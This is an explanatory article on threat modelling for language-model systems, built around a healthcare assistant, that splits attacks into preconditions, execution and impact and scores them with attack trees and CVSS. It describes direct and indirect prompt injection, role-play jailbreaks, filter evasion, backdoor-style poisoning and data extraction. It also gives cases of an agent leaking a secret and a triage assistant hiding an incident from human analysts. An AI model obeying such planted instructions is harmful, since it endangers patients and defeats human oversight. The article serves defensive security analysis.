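# Splitting attack paths into preconditions, execution and impact, and sorting security controls by where they act

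## Background: attacks on systems built around a language model

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in reply. Organisations usually place it inside a larger system, where other programs collect a user's question, fetch records, pass this material to the model and act on its answer. An attacker can therefore start at many points outside the model, for example with a stolen password, a laptop infected with malware, or a web page that the system will later read.

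An attack path is a sequence of conditions and actions that leads from an attacker's starting position to a harmful goal. Analysts can split such a path into preconditions (what must hold before the attack is possible), execution (what the attacker does) and impact (the resulting harm). This split is useful because security controls act at different points along the path. Some keep attackers away from the system, some make the attack harder for those who reach it, and others limit the harm if the attack succeeds. In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2025) drew such paths for a healthcare assistant built around a language model.

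### The vocabulary of security analysis

A threat is a possibility of harm, so it can exist before anyone has done anything. The *threat source* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms is worded broadly: "any circumstance or event with the potential to adversely impact" an organisation, its assets or individuals through an information system.

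A vulnerability is a weakness through which a threat can become real. NIST's entry for *vulnerability* covers weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls as well as in the system itself, so a hospital that never cancels the passwords of former staff has a vulnerability even if its software has no bugs. According to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, vulnerabilities can arise as early as the design phase, so there is good reason to look for them before anyone writes code.

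An attack is a concrete attempt, such as when someone emails a particular nurse, obtains her password and logs in. NIST defines the *attack surface* as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. For a chat assistant, this includes the text box and any database, web page or translation service the assistant reads from.

A control is any technical or organisational measure that reduces the risk from an attack. A login check is a control, and so is a rule that a doctor must sign every prescription.

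Analysts usually classify the harm by the security property the attacker violates. Confidentiality means only authorized people can read the data. Integrity means nobody has tampered with the data or the system's behavior. Availability means the system works when people need it.

### The healthcare assistant

In *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, Nagaraja and Bahsi adapted openCHA, an open-source framework for conversational health agents, which are programs that answer patients' or doctors' questions in ordinary language and can consult other services to do so. openCHA reaches its language model through a provider's programming interface (API), but their version runs a ready-made model on the operator's own infrastructure so that patient data need not be sent to the provider. They also moved the healthcare platform, which openCHA treats as an outside resource, inside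 the system because it holds the patient records.

The resulting assistant has five components: a web application, the healthcare platform, an orchestrator, a set of external resources and the language model. Following a question through the system is the easiest way to see what each one does.

A patient or clinician types a question into the web application, which passes it to the orchestrator, the software that plans tasks, calls tools and passes context to and from the model. Inside the orchestrator, a task executor extracts the necessary information from the question. It sends questions that are not in English to a translator. It can also request the patient's history from the healthcare platform, look up clinical knowledge in a knowledge base, or call analysis models that compute something from the patient's data. The translator, knowledge base and analysis models are external resources.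 A task planner, also part of the orchestrator, decides which steps will lead to an answer. It sends the language model structured prompts containing the question and the collected material, and the two exchange messages until they produce a satisfactory answer. A store called the data pipeline keeps the intermediate results for later steps.

Two features of this arrangement are important for security. The language model reads text from several sources at once, not just from the user. The orchestrator also has a memory, so a false statement that enters the data pipeline at one step can distort later steps. Nagaraja and Bahsi drew eight trust boundaries through the system, which separate parts that trust one another from parts that do not, and treated all input to and output from the language model as a potential attack surface.

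In their design, the operator uses a supplier's model as delivered, so they left the risk of poisoned training data to the supplier's contract and ignored fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data. Their later papers include both as forms of model tampering.

What might an attacker want from this assistant? Nagaraja and Bahsi work with three goals:

- **Interfering with medical procedures.** The attacker makes the assistant produce a wrong diagnosis, recommend the wrong drug or set off a procedure that no one approved. An instruction to disregard a patient's allergy and continue with penicillin would do it. The loss is mainly one of integrity.
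- **Leaking patient records.** This is a loss of confidentiality, and it does not always take a break-in to the records database. If the system stores recent answers to save time and fails to keep users apart, one user can receive an answer that the assistant prepared for another.
- **Disrupting access.** The attacker floods the assistant with requests, say, or sets its tools and agents calling one another in an endless loop. The records may remain secret and correct throughout. A doctor in an emergency department still cannot see them, which is a loss of availability.

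### Three families of threat, and prompt injection

Nagaraja and Bahsi sort the threats to such a system, which come from different branches of security research, into three families. Conventional threats are those that any networked system faces, such as a man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone intercepts the traffic between a user and the web application and reads or alters it. Adversarial threats target machine-learning models themselves. In model extraction, for example, an attacker queries a model many times and uses the answers to build a copy. Conversational threats exploit the system's acceptance of input in ordinary language, and the main example is prompt injection.

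In practice, attackers combine these families. An attacker may need a conventional attack, such as stealing a password, before starting a conversational one. A security team that studies network intrusions and a data-science team that studies model behaviour may each see only half of such an attack, and neither half looks alarming by itself.

In prompt injection, a language model follows an attacker's instructions. This can happen because the model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents as text, and has no reliable way to tell which passages it should obey and which are only material to work on. It may therefore follow a sentence in a medical article that reads like a command.

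In direct prompt injection, the attacker supplies the instructions through the assistant's own input. Nagaraja and Bahsi list four methods. The attacker can write the text by hand, such as by asking the model to play a role in which its restrictions do not apply, or use an optimisation algorithm to refine the wording until the model complies. The attacker can also encode or disguise the text so that a content filter misses it, or skip the text box and change the parameters of the request that the web application sends.

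In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the model will read later, without needing to converse with the assistant. The instructions may be in a public data source that the system retrieves from or in an email that it processes automatically. An attacker can also trick a user into copying and pasting text that contains them, or embed them in an image to make them harder to find. In the healthcare assistant, someone who can alter what the knowledge base returns could mislead a doctor who asked an innocent question.

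The two forms need different defences. A strict login check keeps a stranger from typing into the assistant, but it doesn't stop the assistant from fetching a doctored article for a legitimate user.

Nagaraja and Bahsi found prompt injection at two points of their system, in the data flow from the user to the web application and at the language model itself. They conclude that controls can go at several levels. An input filter can clean incoming prompts, and fine-tuning can teach the model to reject improper ones. Security staff would handle the filter and data scientists the fine-tuning, and Nagaraja and Bahsi observe that these teams often work separately. Their hypothetical operator uses the model as delivered, so it could not add fine-tuning without changing the design.

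### From a list of threats to a path

*Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Jaal and Bahsi, 2025) describes threat modelling as an analysis that teams typically do early on to identify a system's attack surfaces and the threats that apply to it. A common method is STRIDE, named for six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying one's actions afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analyst diagrams the system's parts and data flows, then checks which of the six threats apply to each element.

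Nagaraja and Bahsi's diagram of the healthcare assistant has 49 elements: five outside entities, thirty-three data flows, seven processes and four data stores. They had room to print the analysis of only four elements, one of each kind, and those four alone account for more than twenty threats.

A list like this is good for coverage, but it is much less help to a designer with a limited budget because it does not show how the entries depend on one another. Four of the entries are an outsider stealing a user's account, malware taking over a user's computer, an employee misusing legitimate access, and someone injecting a malicious prompt. On an attack path, the first three are alternative ways to get a prompt in front of the model, and the injection is what the attacker does after any of them has succeeded. From the list alone, the designer might reasonably treat them as four separate problems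 and look for four controls.

This affects the hospital's choice of which control to pay for. A hardware login key makes account theft much harder, but it does not stop the employee, who logs in legitimately. If the employee's route is just as easy, the hospital has paid for a control that leaves the path about as open as before. A restriction on which instructions the model will act on applies after the routes meet, so it affects all of them. The restriction may still be a poor one, since the designer can use the path only to see where a good one would help.

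Attack paths also show where one control helps against several attacks. An attacker who takes over a user's session can alter a treatment recommendation or read the patient's records, so better session protection helps against both. Because each path ends in a stated harm, the designer can ask whether preventing that harm is worth the cost. That question is hard to answer for an entry that reads "tampering, data flow". Nagaraja and Bahsi similarly complain that the threats such methods produce are "usually abstract and vague", which makes it hard to estimate likelihood and impact properly.

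Attack paths take longer to work out than lists, and they leave out any entry route that no one thought of, so a designer who has guarded every path in the drawing may feel safer than they are. A systematic list gives some protection against this, which is presumably why the authors built their paths from the STRIDE results rather than starting afresh.

### Where the scheme comes from

Neha Nagaraja of Northern Arizona University and Hayretdin Bahsi, who works there and at Tallinn University of Technology, developed the scheme over three papers. The first, *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, presents the threat model and appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Information Systems Security and Privacy, held in Porto in February 2025. It contains the architecture, the three families and the list of threats, but no risk ratings.

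The goal-driven risk assessment went online as a preprint in March 2026, but Nagaraja already had a slot for it at HealthSec 2025, a one-day workshop on cybersecurity in healthcare. The IEEE, an engineering society, published it in the workshop proceedings of the December 2025 Annual Computer Security Applications Conference. The paper arranges threats into paths towards each goal, but for lack of space it gives the detailed assessment only for interference with medical procedures. It rates each risk by multiplying a likelihood score by an impact score. Misdiagnosis of a critical illness scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, giving 20, while a mix-up of context between two patients scores 3 for each, giving 9. The likelihood for misdiagnosis is that of the most feasible path, direct prompt injection, rather than an average over all paths, on the sensible assumption that an attacker would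 choose the most feasible one.

The other paper of March 2026, also a preprint, covers all three goals in detail. It adds the controls, with a rough cost level for each, and replaces the likelihood ratings with scores based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public standard for rating how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much harm it does. The authors had announced both changes at the end of the workshop paper, along with a plan to have clinicians and security practitioners check their results.

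In this last paper they also remark that "attack path" is, strictly speaking, the wrong term. The details of an attack depend on a particular system, and they did their analysis during early requirements, before there was one. Each step on their paths is therefore a threat, and "threat path" would be the accurate name. They keep "attack path" because they draw the paths as attack trees (diagrams with the attacker's goal at the root and the ways to reach it as branches) and because readers are more likely to know the term.

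The paths are therefore hypothetical. "Weak authentication" on a path means that a system of this design might have that weakness, not that anyone has found it by inspecting a login page. They also start from the assumption that no controls are in place. A designer can use the paths to decide what to rule out, but only tests on the finished assistant can show whether an attack would succeed against it.

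## The three parts of an attack path: preconditions, execution and final impact

A precondition is something that must be true before an attack step is possible, and the attacker may have to make it true. The execution step is the attacker's action that exploits the system once the preconditions hold. The final impact is the harm that results from completing the path, stated as the security goal that the attack violates. Suppose someone steals a nurse's password, logs in to the healthcare assistant and types a prompt that makes it recommend the wrong drug. The stolen password is a precondition, the prompt is the execution step, and the interference with the patient's treatment is the final impact.

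That example is easy to divide. Many others are harder, partly because "precondition" can mean two different things.

### States and events

In their workshop paper, Nagaraja and Bahsi define preconditions as the "system states, vulnerabilities, or assumptions that must hold for an attack to be feasible". An ordinary fact about the system can therefore be a precondition. If the hospital retrains its model every month, that schedule is a precondition for poisoning the model, even though retraining may be sensible.

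Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, instead describe preconditions as "what must already have gone wrong" before an exploit becomes usable, and as the way the attacker first gains leverage over the system. In their example, an attacker who wants to misroute tasks or poison the assistant's shared memory must first compromise the orchestration workflow. This wording suggests that a precondition is an event, usually one the attacker caused.

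Both kinds of precondition appear in the later paper. For prompt injection, most are events in which the attacker steals a user's credentials, infects a user's device, obtains an API key or intercepts traffic. For attacks on the orchestrator, they are missing integrity checks, weak authentication and unvalidated shared memory. Those flaws may have been present since installation, and the attacker only has to find them.

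The difference affects what a defender can do. The hospital controls most states directly, so it can remove a precondition by, for example, no longer retraining the model. It can't stop criminals from sending phishing emails, only make a stolen password harder to get or less useful. An event also requires some effort from the attacker, which an analyst can try to estimate, while a missing rate limit requires none.

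Events also have preconditions. Stealing a password by email requires an address to write to and a login page that accepts a password alone. An analyst could trace these preconditions back indefinitely, so the path needs a stated starting point. Without one, analysts can only decide arbitrarily whether the theft is part of the path or happened before it.

The broad definition at the start of this section allows a precondition to be either a state or an event. Labeling each precondition as one or the other is still useful, because "weak authentication" and "stolen credentials" look alike in a diagram but call for different work.

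### Where execution stops and impact starts

Nagaraja and Bahsi define the execution phase as observable attack behaviour, such as submitting a malicious input, injecting a task into the orchestrator or hijacking a session. Observability helps separate execution from preconditions. A log could show a strange prompt arriving, but it would not show the model's tendency to obey such prompts. That tendency is a state of the system, so it belongs with the preconditions.

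Sometimes the system under attack performs the last action itself. For example, an assistant might read a doctored article and then change a prescription because of it. Execution therefore has to include what the system does under the attacker's influence. Otherwise, the path would omit the most important step of many attacks on language-model systems.

The final impact often comes some steps after the first failure. In an example from the workshop paper, an attacker's prompt makes the model generate text endlessly. The output overloads the part of the system that handles requests, and users can no longer get answers. The overload is an intermediate side effect, and the final impact is the loss of access.

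Nagaraja and Bahsi call this an indirect path because the harm occurs through an intermediate component. On a direct path, the harm follows immediately, as when a corrupted model fails to load. They call a path situational if it works only in unusual circumstances, such as a routing failure that occurs only when two particular agents are active. The label depends on both the attack and the harm. Tampering with the model contributes directly to a misdiagnosis but only indirectly to an unauthorised procedure, which another part of the system has to carry out.

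In the later paper, Nagaraja and Bahsi assign impact only to the attacker's goal, not to the intermediate steps, because the same step can lead to different harms. Hijacking a session, for example, is equally difficult whatever the attacker does next, but the severity depends on the goal. Also assigning harm to the hijacking would count the same damage twice along one path.

### Indirect prompt injection, split into its parts

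A conventional threat list might say in a single line that an attacker injects a malicious prompt through an external knowledge base. In their workshop paper, Nagaraja and Bahsi split this attack into a precondition, an execution phase and a final impact. The precondition is that the assistant uses outside resources, such as a translator or a knowledge base, without sanitising what they return (checking it and removing anything dangerous). In the execution phase, the attacker inserts a hidden instruction into an outside source that the assistant trusts. The final impact is unauthorised interference with medical care, for example when the model recommends a drug that the patient must not take.

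Splitting the attack path shifts attention from the malicious prompt, which the single line emphasises, to the unsanitised input. Nagaraja and Bahsi point out that knowledge-base poisoning has the same precondition. The text planted in that attack may contain no instruction, only a false statement such as a dose ten times too high.

Two attacks that share a precondition may still need different remedies. A filter that searches retrieved text for commands would miss the false dose, because that reads like any other sentence about dosage. Checking who wrote an entry, and whether it has changed since a clinician approved it, could help against both attacks. "Unsanitised" can mean that the filter or the source check is missing, so the analyst should write down which.

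A few sentences before the example, Nagaraja and Bahsi give a malicious instruction in an external resource as an example of a precondition, but in the worked split, inserting that instruction is the execution. Either choice is defensible, because the attacker edits the article first and the assistant may not retrieve it for a doctor until weeks later. If the exploit happens when the model follows the instruction, the planted text is already in place and counts as a precondition. If the exploit is the attacker's own last action, planting the text is the execution. In the later paper, hiding the instruction is a precondition nested inside the execution branch, which is a compromise between the two.

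The route to this attack has a more serious problem. In both papers, every prompt injection requires the attacker to compromise the prompt channel first, by one of the routes already listed or by being a malicious user, and then inject instructions directly or indirectly. This order suits direct injection, but not an indirect attack by someone who edits a public medical article and never logs in. Taken literally, the diagrams would imply that a strong login check protects against doctored articles. Indirect injection needs its own preconditions, and the unsanitised input in the worked example is a good first one.

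### Three more attacks

Three other attacks on the healthcare assistant divide like this, using the conditions that Nagaraja and Bahsi list:

| Attack | Preconditions | Execution step | Final impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session takeover | Weak authentication, poor separation between users, or conversation data that remains after a session ends | The attacker steals the token that identifies a session, or plants a session identifier that the system later accepts | Altered treatment advice or leaked patient records |
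| Model poisoning | Access to the training data or pipeline, a scheduled retraining, and weak filtering of the data | The attacker adds corrupt training examples, some of which may make the model misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears | Wrong diagnoses or unsafe advice |
| Training-data extraction | A model that has memorised patient records, an interface that the attacker can query, and weak limits on queries or outputs | The attacker writes prompts that lead the model to reproduce text from the records | Leaked patient records |

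In the second column, it matters whether an attack needs all the conditions or only one. For model poisoning, the workshop paper requires all three together. The later paper lists them with "or", although it then has the attack follow when "these conditions are satisfied". The workshop version makes more sense, because corrupt data cannot affect a model that nobody retrains. If the attacker does need all three conditions, the hospital can close the path by removing any one of them, rather than having to remove all three.

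Session takeover has the opposite problem. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat any one of its three weaknesses as sufficient, which is doubtful for leftover conversation data. Such data increases what the attacker finds after taking over the session, but it doesn't help anyone steal a token. In the workshop paper, they add that the attacker must first obtain session credentials, intercept traffic or gain insider access. A takeover therefore seems to need both a weakness in how the system handles sessions (a state) and some means of reaching it (an event).

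An attacker can extract training data without breaking into anything. The model may have memorised records because it fitted its training examples too closely or because the hospital did not anonymise them properly, and either would be a failure. But the attack also needs a query interface, which the hospital may have opened deliberately because the product's purpose is to let patients ask questions. This is a good reason not to require every precondition to be a failure.

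The final impact can also be smaller than a copied record. In a membership inference attack, the attacker learns only whether a particular patient's data was in the training set. Nagaraja and Bahsi count this as a possible breach of confidentiality. If the hospital trained the model on patients from an HIV clinic, membership alone would suggest that the patient has HIV.

### Older ways of dividing an attack

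Security researchers have described attacks by their conditions for decades. *A Requires/Provides Model for Computer Attacks* (Steven Templeton and Karl Levitt, 2000) describes each step of an attack by the capabilities it requires and the capabilities it provides. Two steps fit together when the first provides something the second requires. For example, phishing provides the password that logging in requires, and logging in provides access to the assistant's text box. An analyst can use such descriptions to find combinations of steps that nobody has written down as a complete attack.

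"Requires" is close to "precondition", but "provides" is different from "final impact". A step provides something to the attacker, while an impact is a loss to the hospital or its patients. For example, a stolen password is useful to the attacker, but no patient has been harmed when it is stolen. The requires/provides model also treats every step the same way, so it doesn't single out a final one.

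Attack graphs apply similar reasoning to whole networks. Each possible exploit has preconditions and postconditions, which are the facts that become true once it succeeds. Software starts from known facts about the network, applies every exploit whose preconditions hold, adds the postconditions to the facts and repeats. The resulting graph shows the routes an attacker could take.

MulVAL, one such tool, represents each machine by its installed software, running services, file permissions and network connections. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) extended it in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* because these facts leave out what a machine-learning file is for. The original tool represents a file of training data like any other file, but an attacker who changes that data can influence the model's decisions, so the effects reach well beyond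 the machine that stores it.

Nagaraja and Bahsi chose trees over attack graphs because graphs need details, such as known vulnerabilities and network access rules, that designers often lack early on. The preconditions in their trees are less precise as a result. Software can check whether a particular version of a program is present, but it can't do much with a precondition that just reads "weak authentication" until someone decides what counts as weak.

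The closest match to the three parts is in CAPEC (Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification), a public catalogue of attack methods from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. According to MITRE's *Schema Documentation* (2023), a catalogue entry can have a field for prerequisites, the conditions that must exist for this type of attack to succeed. An execution-flow field contains the steps that an attacker typically performs, and usually appears only in the most detailed entries. The consequences field contains the security property that the attack violates, such as confidentiality, and can also include the technical effect.

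CAPEC has separate fields for the attacker's skills and resources, which keeps "the attacker can write code" distinct from "the system accepts unchecked input". Its CanPrecede and CanFollow links connect attacks that form a chain. CAPEC also contains an early version of sorting controls by where they act, since MITRE expects mitigations to make the target more resilient, reduce its attack surface or reduce the impact of a successful attack.

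The main difference is where they record harm. Each CAPEC entry lists consequences, even for attacks that usually come in the middle of a chain. Nagaraja and Bahsi wait until the end of the path and describe the harm to the particular system, such as a wrong diagnosis. CAPEC could hardly be that specific, because it has to serve banks and power stations as well as hospitals. The two work well together, with CAPEC supplying candidate steps and the analyst deciding where they lead in the particular design.

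These terms can be confused with those in another MITRE catalogue, *ATLAS* (2020), which covers attacks on AI systems and which MITRE still updates. Its sixteen tactics, the goals an attacker pursues at different stages of an operation, include "Execution" and "Impact". In ATLAS, Execution means getting malicious code to run, but on an attack path, a typed sentence that changes a prescription is an execution step whether or not any code runs.

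"Impact" also has a different meaning in ATLAS, where it covers techniques for disrupting availability or compromising integrity. Stealing data mostly falls under a separate tactic, Exfiltration, so a leak of patient records would be the final impact of an attack path without being an ATLAS Impact. MITRE also notes that attackers may use Impact techniques as cover for a confidentiality breach, in which case the ATLAS Impact comes before the harm the attacker is after. Copying ATLAS labels straight into a three-part table will therefore put some entries in the wrong column.

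### Cases that strain the definitions

A nurse with a valid account can type a malicious prompt without stealing anything. Nagaraja and Bahsi list "malicious user" as a precondition, meaning an authorised user who deliberately enters harmful content. But entering the content is the execution step, and the login check has worked as intended. Treating the nurse's account as the attacker's starting position is cleaner. The remaining preconditions are then states, such as the assistant letting any account override an allergy warning.

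*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in systems where several AI agents work together, distinguishes four starting positions for an attacker, rather than the usual two of insider and outsider. The attacker may control content or services outside the system, use the system through an authorised account, control one or more of the participating agents, or control shared infrastructure such as the coordinator. An attacker who controls infrastructure may start with access that would take an outsider weeks to gain.

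Even an outsider may not need to compromise anything. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes an assistant that helps a security team sort its alerts. An attacker plants instructions in content that the assistant later retrieves. The assistant follows them, downgrades a serious incident and doesn't pass it to a human analyst. The attacker has stolen no credentials and exploited no server, so an analyst who looked only for break-ins would miss the attack. The attack still has preconditions. The attacker must be able to get text into a source that the assistant reads, and the assistant must fail to separate evidence from instructions.

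Another difficulty is that the harm from one attack can make the next one possible. An attacker who copies a model can study the copy to find inputs that mislead the original. MITRE mentions that stolen data can be valuable intellectual property and can also help the attacker prepare later operations. The theft is then the final impact of one path and a precondition of another, so an impact is final only with respect to a chosen goal.

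Nagaraja and Bahsi's diagrams show why the goal has to be explicit. They place model extraction under interference with medical procedures, but copying a model does not change anyone's treatment. On that path, extraction can only be preparation for something else, and covering the owner's loss of a valuable model would need a fourth goal alongside their three. A related problem arises when an attack only partly succeeds. If someone hijacks a session, reads a patient's history and then fails to alter the treatment, the treatment path shows no harm, so the leak needs its own path.

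Some attacks consist entirely of steps that look harmless on their own. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maintenance task whose written procedure tells an agent to read a "deployment check" value from a local file and enter it in a DNS record, part of the public directory that computers use to find one another. Both operations are routine, but the value is the server's secret credential, and whoever controls that DNS domain can read it.

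The execution step here is the whole sequence, including the transfer of the value from the first operation to the second, because agents routinely read files and update records. The preconditions are that the agent has permission for both operations, that the attacker can influence the procedure, and that nothing in the system connects the secret's origin with its destination. An analyst who insists on finding one malicious action will probably pick the DNS update because it comes last, and may then propose blocking an operation that the organisation needs.

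The same thing can happen between agents. Yang and colleagues note that every exchange in a system may be valid while the whole run is unsafe, because a summary or translation leaves out where a request came from and who authorised it. A later agent may then act on an outsider's request as if it came from the operator. This omission is part of how the attack proceeds, although the agent that wrote the summary did nothing unusual.

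Finally, there may be no attacker. In one risk described in the workshop paper, information from one patient's session contaminates another's, and the assistant recommends tests based on the wrong history. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this to poor memory isolation or faults in the orchestrator, and a misconfiguration can be enough to cause it. Their later paper lists bugs and logic flaws, as well as manipulation, as reasons the orchestrator might send tasks to the wrong agent.

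Such a case involves a faulty state and harm, but no attacker's action connects them. Allahbakhsh and colleagues would not call it a penetration, which for them requires a feasible route for an adversary, a defined threat model, observable behaviour that the AI shaped and a violated objective. The distinction is useful for security testing, but it makes no difference to a patient with the wrong diagnosis. An analyst can record the accident in the same table and leave the execution column empty. Clearing the assistant's memory between patients removes the precondition for both the accident and a deliberate attack, whereas a tool that looks for suspicious prompts would not prevent the accident.

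### What the analyst has to fix first

Most of these disputes go away once the analyst has settled the goal, the system boundary and the attacker's starting position.

The goal determines where the path ends. "Compromise the assistant" is too vague, because a hijacked session would already satisfy it. "Cause a patient to receive a drug that the record forbids" gives a clear end point, and everything before it is either a precondition or part of the execution. Yang and colleagues similarly say that a threat model should name the protected party as well as the protected property. This matters in a hospital, where the patient's interests can easily differ from the software supplier's.

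The boundary determines which events happen to the system and limits the harm that can appear on a path. Nagaraja and Bahsi define all three of their goals within the healthcare assistant's security domain and leave out an attacker's movement into other systems. If an attacker used a hijacked assistant to get into the hospital's payroll system, Nagaraja and Bahsi's paths would not include that step.

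The attacker's starting position determines which preconditions are already met. Describing it as "outsider" or "insider" is often too coarse. Bitton and colleagues list eleven kinds of access to a machine-learning system and distinguish, for example, an attacker who sees only the model's decision from one who also sees its confidence. The description should include what the attacker can change, since two people with the same type of account may have different permissions. It should also include whether the user and the operator are different people. Zhang and colleagues treat the user as a possible adversary in a company, where the operator limits what users may do, but someone who runs an agent for themselves is both user and operator.

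These choices determine which part of the attack path the doctored medical article belongs to. Suppose the goal is to interfere with treatment, the attacker is an outsider and the knowledge base is inside the boundary. Planting the instruction is then an action against the system, so it is part of the execution. The preconditions are that the knowledge base accepts unchecked edits and that the assistant passes the text on without sanitising it. If another company runs the knowledge base and it is outside the boundary, the planted instruction becomes a precondition that the hospital has to assume may already be there, and execution begins when the assistant retrieves the article. The hospital can check edits before they go live in the first case, but in the second it can't check anything earlier than the search results.

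## Joining the parts in a tree and scoring the path

Unlike a table, a tree diagram shows which preconditions and execution steps are alternatives and which the attacker needs together. It also lets an analyst combine the scores for individual steps into one score for the whole path.

### Attack trees and attack-defense trees

In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) explained the method with the example of a safe. The attacker's goal, opening the safe, is the root of the tree. The root has four branches: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it so badly that it is easy to open later. Some of these branch further; for example, a thief can learn the combination by finding it written down or by getting it from the owner. The endpoints of the branches are called leaves.

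An analyst can give each leaf a value, such as what the step would cost the attacker, and work upwards to the root. A node costs as much as its cheapest branch if the branches are alternatives, or the sum of its branches if the attacker needs all of them. In Schneier's example of opening a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. A higher salary for that person might raise the bribe to $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, because the thief would switch to threats.

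An attack-defense tree is an attack tree with controls attached to the nodes they affect. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2014) surveys this kind of diagram and its relatives. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a diagram whose arrows never lead back to their starting point. A node in a DAG, such as a hijacked session, can belong to several branches, which a strict tree doesn't allow.

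Nagaraja and Bahsi drew one attack-defense tree for each of their three attacker goals. A control in these trees makes a node harder for the attacker but doesn't delete it. This is realistic because attackers sometimes get past a login key.

### The three connectors

The trees use three connectors. OR requires at least one child. For example, OR joins malware on a nurse's computer and a stolen password, because either one lets the attacker send prompts in the nurse's name. AND requires every child, in any order. SAND (sequential AND) requires every child in a fixed order.

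Nagaraja and Bahsi give every attack path the same basic form, P SAND V, where P is the set of preconditions and V is the execution step. Other connectors inside P and V show the choices. In their simplified tree for leaking patient records, the root is the leak, P contains two alternatives (a malicious user and an attacker who intercepts the traffic), and V is prompt injection.

### Scoring a single step

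CVSS gives a software flaw a score from 0 to 10, built from one part for exploitability and one for impact. FIRST, the non-profit organisation that owns the standard, defines exploitability in version 3.1 as:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

An analyst rates each of the four factors in words, and the standard turns the rating into a weight.

| Factor | What it measures | Ratings and weights |
|---|---|---|
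| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker must be to the target | Network 0.85; adjacent network 0.62; local 0.55; physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85; low (an ordinary user) 0.62; high (such as an administrator) 0.27 |
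| User interaction (UI) | Whether someone other than the attacker has to take part | None 0.85; required 0.62 |

The privilege weights in the table apply when the damage stays within the area that one security authority controls, which CVSS calls unchanged scope. An attack that works reliably over a network, without an account or anyone's help, has the highest possible exploitability score, 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. An attack that needs physical access to the machine, administrator rights, luck and a user's cooperation scores 0.12.

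The formula approximates a ranking, according to FIRST, so these numbers are not success rates. Specialists assigned ratings and severity groups to real vulnerabilities, then adjusted the formula until its scores matched the groups to within half a point. A step that scores 2.84 is therefore harder than one that scores 3.89, but there is no reason to think it is 27% less likely to succeed. CVSS has a separate metric, exploit code maturity, for how likely attackers are to use a flaw. Nagaraja and Bahsi estimate likelihood with the exploitability formula, which does not include that metric.

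At the design stage there are no flaws to score yet, so Nagaraja and Bahsi use the ratings of published vulnerabilities. These have identifiers in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, and many have official CVSS ratings. For each leaf, they look for a vulnerability that involves the same technique and a similarly placed attacker. If several fit, they use the easiest to exploit. If none fits, they adapt the ratings of a similar flaw and record their reasons.

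This works reasonably well for actions such as hijacking a session, but it is awkward for preconditions that are just facts about the system. A missing rate limit scores 2.84 in their trees, though the attacker does nothing to cause it. The score describes an attack on another product that lacked a limit. They leave one such fact, a model's memorisation of patient records, out of the arithmetic because CVSS measures only the attacker's reach and effort.

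### Combining the scores

For an OR node, Nagaraja and Bahsi take the highest exploitability among the children, because the attacker will choose the easiest. For an AND node, they take the lowest, because the hardest requirement decides how difficult the whole is. SAND uses the minimum too, so a path is as exploitable as its harder half:

E(path) = min(E(P), E(V*))

The asterisk marks an adjustment to the attack complexity of the execution step. Nagaraja and Bahsi reason that a stable foothold makes the exploit easier, while one that depends on rare timing makes it harder. They therefore replace the step's own attack complexity with a rating taken from the preconditions. The rating is low if more than half of the preconditions have low complexity, and high otherwise, including when there is a tie.

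They pass on only this one factor. The execution step keeps its own attack vector, privileges and user interaction, because those describe where the exploit happens. Copying them from the preconditions would count the same obstacle twice, once when the attacker gets in and again when the attacker uses that access.

Impact enters the calculation only at the root. The analyst rates the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) as none (0), low (0.22) or high (0.56), and then calculates:

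Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

The base score is the sum of impact and path exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. Counting impact twice could push the sum past the cap. For example, if the hijacked session and the injected prompt each had an impact of 3.60, the sum for an easy path would be more than 11.

### The prompt-injection path in full

The goal here is to interfere with medical procedures. Nagaraja and Bahsi list five alternative preconditions, all of which the attacker can carry out over a network:

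| Precondition | Complexity | Privileges | User interaction | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking a user's account | Low | Low | None | 2.84 |
| Hijacking a user's machine | Low | None | None | 3.89 |
| Malicious user | Low | Low | None | 2.84 |
| Stolen API key | Low | Low | Required | 2.07 |
| Intercepting the web session | High | None | None | 2.22 |

The account score, for instance, is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84. Since any one of the five is enough, E(P) is the maximum score, the hijacked machine's 3.89. Four of the five have low complexity, so the majority rule gives the execution step low complexity.

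The execution step is either direct or indirect injection. Nagaraja and Bahsi rate both as possible over a network without privileges or user interaction. With low complexity added, both score 3.89, and so does the OR node that joins them. The path score is min(3.89, 3.89) = 3.89.

For impact, they rate the loss of integrity as high and the losses of confidentiality and availability as none. This gives an impact score of 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. Adding the exploitability score of 3.89 gives 7.49, which rounds up to a base score of 7.5. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High in CVSS.

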